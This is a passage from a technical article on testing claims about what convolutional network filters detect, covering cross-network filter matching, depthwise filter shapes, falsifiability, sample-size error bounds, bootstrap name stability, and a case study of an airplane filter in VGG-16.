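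The networks may still have learned the same things but divided them differently among their filters. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six filters for human faces where another uses five, which leaves one of the six without a match. They tested this by predicting each filter's activations from a weighted sum of the activations of the other network's filters. A good prediction needed an average of 4.7 filters out of 96 in the first layer and 2.5 filters in the second. In the three deeper layers, the predictions were poor however many filters they used, and Li and colleagues did not fully understand why. In at least the first two layers, small groups of filters in different networks carry similar information, although the individual filters often differ.

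*Rosetta Neurons* looks only for neurons that do match. It compares eight networks, including classifiers, networks trained without labels and image generators. It runs 1,600 generated images through them, correlates the neurons' feature maps, and keeps a pair only if each neuron is among the other's five closest matches. This typically yields about 50 shared concepts, such as noses, outlines, shading and the colour red.

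It is impressive that networks with such different designs and training have any neurons in common. But a ResNet-50, one of the designs compared, has more than 20,000 channels, so 50 concepts cover a small part of it, even if each concept includes several neurons. The rule for keeping a pair also sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons can be each other's closest match without being very similar. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives examples of such pairs in vision transformers and language models of increasing size.

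Matches between networks are evidence about the task and the images. If networks with different random starts and different goals all develop a filter for noses, then noses are probably useful for many tasks, or easy to learn from photographs. We still don't know how long any particular filter will keep detecting noses. Suppose four ImageNet networks have closely matching dog filters, and someone fine-tunes all four on scenes. All four filters might become horse filters and match each other as well as before, though none would have kept its concept. But a filter that appears in only one network could keep the same response through every later round of training.

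### Shapes that recur in depthwise filters

Many newer convolutional networks use depthwise filters, each of which applies to only one channel. A separate layer of one-by-one filters then combines the results. A seven-by-seven depthwise filter has only 49 weights, so you can display it as one picture, even deep in the network. An ordinary filter in the last layers of VGG-16 would need 512 pictures, one for each input channel.

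*Unveiling the Unseen* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2024) examined millions of depthwise filters from networks trained on ImageNet and found that the same few shapes recurred. The most common has a bright centre and a darker surround, or the reverse. Others have a bright side and a dark side, like the edge filter, or form a cross. Ordinary filters from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks showed no such patterns.

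To count the shapes, the researchers trained a small network to compress each filter into a single number and reconstruct the filter from it. Similar filters get similar numbers, so the researchers could divide the range into sections and name each one by its shape. A filter counted as a match if its cosine similarity to a reconstructed shape was above 0.7. Matching filters can still look visibly different, but two random seven-by-seven filters would usually have a similarity within about 0.15 of zero. In one version of ConvNeXt V2, 97% of the filters matched a shape, compared with 81% in a HorNet and 57% in a ConvMixer, whose filters were noisier.

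The shapes seem to depend on the training images. In a ConvMixer trained on all of ImageNet, they emerged gradually over the first 50 passes through the data. When Babaiee and colleagues trained the same design on only ten ImageNet classes, or on CIFAR-10, no clear shapes appeared. They suggest that the shapes come with a general understanding of images rather than with memorising. The ten-class network is only weak evidence for this, because they gave it less varied images and also deliberately trained it to overfit, and either could explain the lack of clear shapes.

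The concept a filter detects depends on what its input channel carries as well as on its weights. A three-by-three filter with 8 in the centre and −1 everywhere else outputs 0 for a uniform patch and 8 for a single white pixel on black. It detects bright dots if its input channel carries brightness, but if the channel carries the activations of a wheel filter, the same weights detect a wheel response stronger than those around it.

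If a filter keeps its meaning, it may transfer between datasets. Babaiee and colleagues later proposed the "master key filters hypothesis", that even deep depthwise filters are general. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) models eight filter shapes from this hypothesis using scale-space theory, which describes images at different levels of blur. *CNN Filter DB* (2022), a large-scale analysis of learned filters, cites earlier work with a different view, in which networks form similar filters in their early layers but increasingly specialised ones in deeper layers.

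If eight shapes are enough for a whole network, depthwise filters should transfer well, but each one can hold very little information. Choosing one shape out of eight takes three bits, too few to distinguish dog heads from the many other things a network recognises. Most of what such a network learns about dogs must be in the one-by-one filters that combine the channels.

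## How to test a claim about a filter's memory

Researchers have mostly tested the six conditions on different filters in different networks. To learn whether one filter remembers snow, someone would have to test all six on that filter and decide beforehand which results would show that it doesn't.

### Deciding what would refute the claim

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that people who study the insides of networks too rarely make such claims. A vivid picture of what activates a filter can make researchers feel they understand the filter, even if the picture is inaccurate. Leavitt and Morcos advise researchers to be more sceptical of results that feel more intuitive.

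They also show how to strengthen a vague claim in steps. For the snow filter, the steps might be:

1. "The snow filter is the foundation of how the network recognises winter scenes." Nobody can refute this without knowing what "foundation" means.
2. "If snow matters to the network, some filter should respond to snow." This could turn out false, but finding such a filter would prove little. A layer with 512 filters may contain one by chance, and the network may ignore it.
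3. "If the network needs the snow filter, switching the filter off should lower accuracy." This names an experiment and a result, although accuracy could fall for reasons unrelated to snow.
4. "Switching the filter off should lower accuracy on snowy scenes in proportion to how selective the filter is for snow. If the network relies more on combinations of filters, removing the direction for snow should do more damage than removing any single filter."

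The last version is the most useful because the same pair of experiments can support one explanation and count against the other. But requiring proportional damage may be too strict. The damage also depends on the weights that later layers give the filter, so a very selective filter with a small weight would break the rule even if the network uses it. It is safer to predict which classes the damage will affect most.

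*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies the same standard to finding faults in networks. A falsifiable claim about a fault needs a part of the network with a stable causal role, a prediction of what changing that part will do, and clear criteria for success or failure. Methods that intervene in the network seem to come closer to this standard, but most of their hypotheses are only weakly or moderately falsifiable.

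### A test for each condition

| Condition | Test | Control | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training produced the response | Measure how well the filter separates the concept from other images before and after training | The same filter at its random starting weights, and other random starts | The untrained filter does about as well |
| The name fits | Use the name to predict activations on new images, including weak ones | Broader, narrower and competing names | Another name predicts the activations better |
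| The filter covers the concept and little else | Count hits and false alarms at a fixed threshold | Similar objects, in a realistic mix of images | The filter misses many examples, or most images above the threshold lack the concept |
| The knowledge sits in that filter | Compare the filter with a learned combination of the whole layer | Other single filters from the layer | The combination detects the concept well, but the filter does little better than the other filters |
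| The network uses it | Switch the filter off and measure the loss for each class | Other filters from the layer with similar average activations | The loss is no larger than for the other filters, or falls on unrelated classes |
| It persists | Repeat the tests of the name and coverage after further training and on other kinds of images | The same filter's scores before the change | The filter no longer favours the concept |

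Phrases such as "about as well" need numbers, which the researcher should write down before seeing any results. For the snow filter, she might require a drop of at least five points on ski resorts and less than one point on bedrooms. Someone else might choose different numbers, but setting them beforehand prevents anyone from adjusting them later to save the claim.

A claim can fail the test in one row and still pass the others. For example, if switching off the snow filter changes nothing, even when any other snow filters are switched off too, the network probably doesn't use it, but "snow" could still be the right name for it.

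The coverage test needs a realistic mix of images because most concepts are rare. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined a unit in a fully connected layer of AlexNet (so not a filter) that looked like an excellent detector of monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activated it most strongly, 59 showed a monarch butterfly. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarch butterflies in the collection, and another 72 did not activate the unit at all.

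Lowering the threshold captures more butterflies but also more images of other things. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the best balance between the share of butterflies above it and the share of other images below it. By their count, more than 99% of the images above this threshold were not of butterflies. Butterflies made up less than 0.2% of the 721,536 images, so even a modest rate of false alarms produced far more false alarms than there were butterflies.

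### Naming as learning in reverse

The tests also need enough images for their results to be reliable. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how many images are needed by treating naming a filter's concept as the inverse of learning. Naming means searching for the concept that best matches a fixed filter, whereas ordinary training means searching for a network that matches fixed labels.

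So a name can match a filter well on the probe dataset but poorly on other images, just as a network can do well on its training images but badly on new ones. We want to know how well the name matches the filter over all images of the relevant kind, and the score from the probe dataset is only an estimate of this.

Yan and colleagues calculated how far off the estimate could be. For IoU, consider only the samples in which the filter is active or the concept is present. The IoU is the share of these in which both are true, so it is an average of yes-or-no results. For n independent results, a standard theorem called Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that such an average is wrong by more than r:

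P(error > r) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nr²)

With |C| candidate concepts, the probability that at least one of their scores is wrong by more than r is at most |C| times as large. If we accept a total probability δ of such an error and solve for r, we get

r = √( ln(2|C| / δ) / (2n) )

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate concepts, we want 95% confidence (so δ is 0.05), and each score comes from 500 independent samples in which the filter or the concept is present. Then ln(2 × 1,000 / 0.05) is about 10.6, and the error r is √(10.6 / 1,000), or about 0.10. Reducing r to 0.02 takes about 13,250 samples per score.

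An error of 0.10 is large compared with Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04. A filter with a measured IoU of 0.04 might have a true IoU of 0.14, or zero. The choice between names is even less certain, because the chosen name's score may be too high by r while the best name's score is too low by r. The chosen name's true IoU could therefore be up to 0.21 lower than the best name's.

The bound covers the worst case, and actual errors are usually smaller. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores relationships between concepts, and accounting for these might allow a tighter bound. In their simulations, the error shrank with the square root of the number of samples, as the formula predicts.

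### What counts as a sample

The formula assumes independent samples, but neighbouring pixels are not independent. If a photograph shows one large dog, thousands of its pixels have the label "dog", but they are all evidence about the same dog. The filter's output is also correlated between pixels, because when Network Dissection enlarges one of AlexNet's 169-position feature maps to 224 by 224 pixels, it spreads each activation over about 300 pixels. Treating every pixel as a separate sample would make the error seem far too small, so counting images is more cautious.

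That can require a large collection. In their simulations, Yan and colleagues count a filter as active for the top 5% of its activations. If these are activations for whole images, 10,000 images guarantee 500 samples, but 13,250 samples require 265,000 images. Gale and colleagues report that Broden, the dataset behind Network Dissection, has 60,000 images. With 1,000 candidates, that guarantees an error of at most about 0.04 for a score based on whole images, which is as large as the cut-off.

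Searching through more names or more filters also widens the error, because each comparison is another chance for a misleadingly high score. The same formula gives:

| Search | Error with 500 samples | Samples needed for an error of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| One filter, one name chosen in advance | 0.06 | about 4,600 |
| One filter, 1,000 names | 0.10 | about 13,250 |
| 512 filters, 1,000 names each | 0.13 | about 21,000 |

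A researcher who states the name in advance needs about a third as many samples as one who searches 1,000 names. Someone who searches a whole layer and publishes only the best example should use the last row, even if the article discusses just one filter.

Some scores take more images to estimate than others. In one simulation, the concept appeared in one sample out of a thousand, so 10,000 samples contained only about ten examples of it. This made the share of the concept's examples that activate the filter much harder to estimate than the IoU. Accuracy had the smallest error, but it failed the missing-labels and extra-labels tests, so estimating it precisely is of little use.

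### Why the check needs new images

Oikarinen and colleagues recommend checking a name on different images from those used to choose it. A concept unrelated to the filter can match its activity on the original images by chance. As an extreme example, suppose a researcher has ten images and a thousand candidate concepts, all unrelated to the filter, and each concept has a 50% chance of being present in any image. A given concept has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the filter's activity on all ten images, and the chance that at least one of the thousand does so is about 62%.

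If the researcher checks this concept on the same ten images, its score is perfect. On ten new images, it will match about five times, as any unrelated concept would. Larger image collections make such coincidences less extreme, but the score of the best-matching concept still tends to be too high, because it was partly due to chance.

The simplest solution is to choose the filter's name using one half of the images and check it on the other half. All the pixels of a photograph should stay in the same half, and so should near-copies, such as successive frames of a video. Otherwise the second half is not really new. If the name fails and the researcher uses the second half to find a better one, she needs a third set of images to check the replacement.

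### A set of possible names

Another way to check a filter's name is to see whether it changes when the probe dataset is slightly different. When Yan and colleagues varied the number of probe images from 100 to 50,000, CLIP-Dissect gave one ResNet-50 unit names including "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage".

To measure this instability, they use the bootstrap, a standard statistical method. The program draws images at random from the probe dataset until it has a collection of the same size. It can draw an image more than once, so some appear several times and others not at all. It then names the filter using this collection, and repeats the process 100 times. The result is a set of names, added one at a time, most frequent first, until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

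If a filter is called "bus" in 70 runs, "van" in 20, "truck" in 6 and "car" in 4, the set is "bus", "van" and "truck", because the first two names cover only 90 runs and the third raises the total to 96. This suggests that the filter responds to large vehicles in general. Unrelated names would be a reason to look for several concepts in the filter, or to doubt that any of the names fits.

Yan and colleagues compared Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Network Dissection tended to give concrete names, while CLIP-Dissect's were more varied and often abstract, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". But CLIP-Dissect also found some concepts that Network Dissection missed, such as "birding" for one unit. They also measured how stable the names were in this network and two others:

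| Network | Method | Runs that gave the most frequent name | Names needed to cover 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Network Dissection | 79.2% | 2.08 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Network Dissection | 27.8% | 6.99 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | CLIP-Dissect | 53.7% | 5.61 |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | Network Dissection | 91.3% | 1.34 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP-Dissect | 51.2% | 5.93 |

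Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection was more stable on the ResNet-50 because it uses the location of each response. This can't be the whole explanation, since it was less stable on ConvNeXt, the other convolutional network. On ConvNeXt, the name it gave a filter most often appeared in little more than a quarter of the runs on average. Someone who named those filters only once would often have got a different name with a slightly different collection.

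A name can be stable across runs and still be wrong. The AlexNet filter for horizontal lines that Network Dissection labelled "crosswalk" might get the same label in all 100 runs if the list has no better name. Yan and colleagues give a minimum probability that the set includes the right name, but only if that name is on the list and its true score is higher than every other name's by some margin. Their calculation also treats the runs as independent, although they all draw on the same original images. If every snowy photograph in the collection also contains mountains, resampling the photographs can't show whether a filter responds to snow or to mountains.

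The method takes little computing time because the network only has to process each image once. In a test of CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt, 100 bootstrap runs added about 30% to the computing time.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can check a naming method on units whose concepts they already know. If it misnames those, there is little reason to trust it on other filters. Oikarinen and colleagues used such units to compare scores. They included the final outputs of classifiers and units from concept bottleneck models, in which training ties each unit of one layer to a labelled concept. They adjusted each score's settings on 5% of the units and tested it on the rest, for the same reason that names need to be tested on new images.

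Output units are much easier to name than filters. Gale and colleagues showed people synthesised images for units in AlexNet and asked whether they could see a familiar object, animal or place. People answered yes 71.2% of the time for output units and 21.7% of the time for filters in the last convolutional layer. At least 80% of people saw something recognisable for 59.3% of the output units, but for only 4.3% of the filters. A method that correctly names most output units may therefore do badly on filters, which may have no single correct name.

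These tests can also favour the wrong score. Yan and colleagues found that AUROC, which measures how often an image with the concept activates a unit more strongly than one without it, gave much more reliable estimates for ResNet-50's output units than for simulated units. They suspect this is because training makes output units especially good at separating their classes.

Researchers can also create a known answer by planting behaviour in a network. Geirhos and colleagues rewired a network so that a unit for feathers produced a synthesised picture of a doughnut. Anyone who knows about the change can see that the picture is misleading. Maini and colleagues trained a network with channels reserved for particular images, so a method for locating memorised images should find those channels.

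A test with planted behaviour can show that a method fails, but success is harder to interpret. Researchers usually put the behaviour in a few known units, whereas ordinary training may spread a concept over many filters or combine several concepts in one. A planted test should include these harder cases. It should also include filters with no concept, because a method that confidently assigns a concept to a random filter has failed, even if it finds every planted concept.

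### The airplane filter

Bau and colleagues found an airplane filter, number 150 in the last convolutional layer, in a VGG-16 trained on scenes. It is a good example of the whole plan because they tested it on new images with new labels. A threshold of 23.4 on the filter's highest activation separated the ImageNet classes "airliner" and "warplane" from the other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

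The strongest evidence is for the claim that the filter's name fits. Bau and colleagues chose the name using photographs of scenes in which a second network had outlined the objects. The ImageNet test used different photographs, with class labels instead of outlines, so neither a lucky choice among 1,825 concepts nor mistakes in the outlines can explain the result. If they calculated the accuracy from the 1,000 airplane photographs and 1,000 others that they plotted, the error is at most about 3 percentage points for a filter chosen in advance, or 5 for the best of 512 filters. Either way, the accuracy is far above the 50% expected from guessing.

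The test doesn't compare "airplane" with similar names, though. A filter for wings, or for any vehicle against the sky, might have done nearly as well on it. Photographs of airplanes inside hangars and of helicopters in the air would help show which name fits the filter.

It is less clear whether the filter responds strongly to airplanes and little else. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplane photographs above the threshold and the share of other photographs below it. An average of 85.6% could mean that both shares are 85.6%, or that 71.2% of the airplane photographs are above the threshold and all the other photographs are below it.

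The difference matters because two classes out of a thousand are only 0.2% of ImageNet if the classes are equally large. Out of 50,000 photographs, 100 would be from the airplane classes and 49,900 would be from others. If both rates are 85.6%, about 86 airplane photographs and 7,190 others exceed the threshold, so only about 1% of the photographs above it are from the airplane classes. A few of the others may have an airplane in the background. A higher threshold would exclude more of the other photographs but miss more airplanes.

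Gale and colleagues measured something similar for buses in a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. Network Dissection had identified seven filters in its last convolutional layer as bus detectors. Gale and colleagues showed the network 100,000 ImageNet photographs, including 300 of buses, and counted the buses among the 100 that activated each filter most strongly. The count was 53 for the best filter and 8 for the worst, while 100 photographs chosen at random would include fewer than one bus on average. All seven filters are clearly selective for buses, but even the best responds very strongly to many other things. Gale and colleagues conclude that such filters are not object detectors, though they accept that this depends on how strictly one uses the term. They are right about the bus filters if a detector must cover its concept and little else. Judging the airplane filter by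 that standard would require the same count.

The evidence that the knowledge is in this filter is also incomplete. One threshold on this filter is enough to find many airplanes, so the information can be read without combining filters. But Bau and colleagues found that more than one filter matches "airplane", and they did not report how much better a learned combination of filters would do on the ImageNet photographs.

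The main article doesn't report what happens when this filter is switched off. Its removal experiments show that the network uses small groups of filters to recognise each kind of scene, so it is reasonable to expect the airplane filter, filter 150, to be in the groups for airfields and runways. If so, removing it should lower accuracy for "airfield", "runway" and "hangar" more than for "bedroom". It should also lower accuracy for those airplane-related scenes more than removing a similar filter does. If it has no such effect, removing the other airplane filters as well would test whether they compensate for its loss.

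The article also doesn't compare the filter with its untrained state. Training probably explains a response this accurate, but airplanes often appear against a plain sky, and some random filters may separate such pictures from others fairly well. To see how much of the 85.6% accuracy has to be explained by learning, one could run the ImageNet photographs through untrained copies of the network and record the best accuracy among each copy's 512 filters.

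The filter's response persists from scenes to ImageNet photographs in which the airplane is the main subject. The article gives no result for the filter on drawings or after further training. The simplest test would be to fine-tune the network on a task without airplanes and apply the same threshold again. If accuracy drops but a new threshold restores it, only the scale of the activations has changed, and the filter still separates airplanes from other things.
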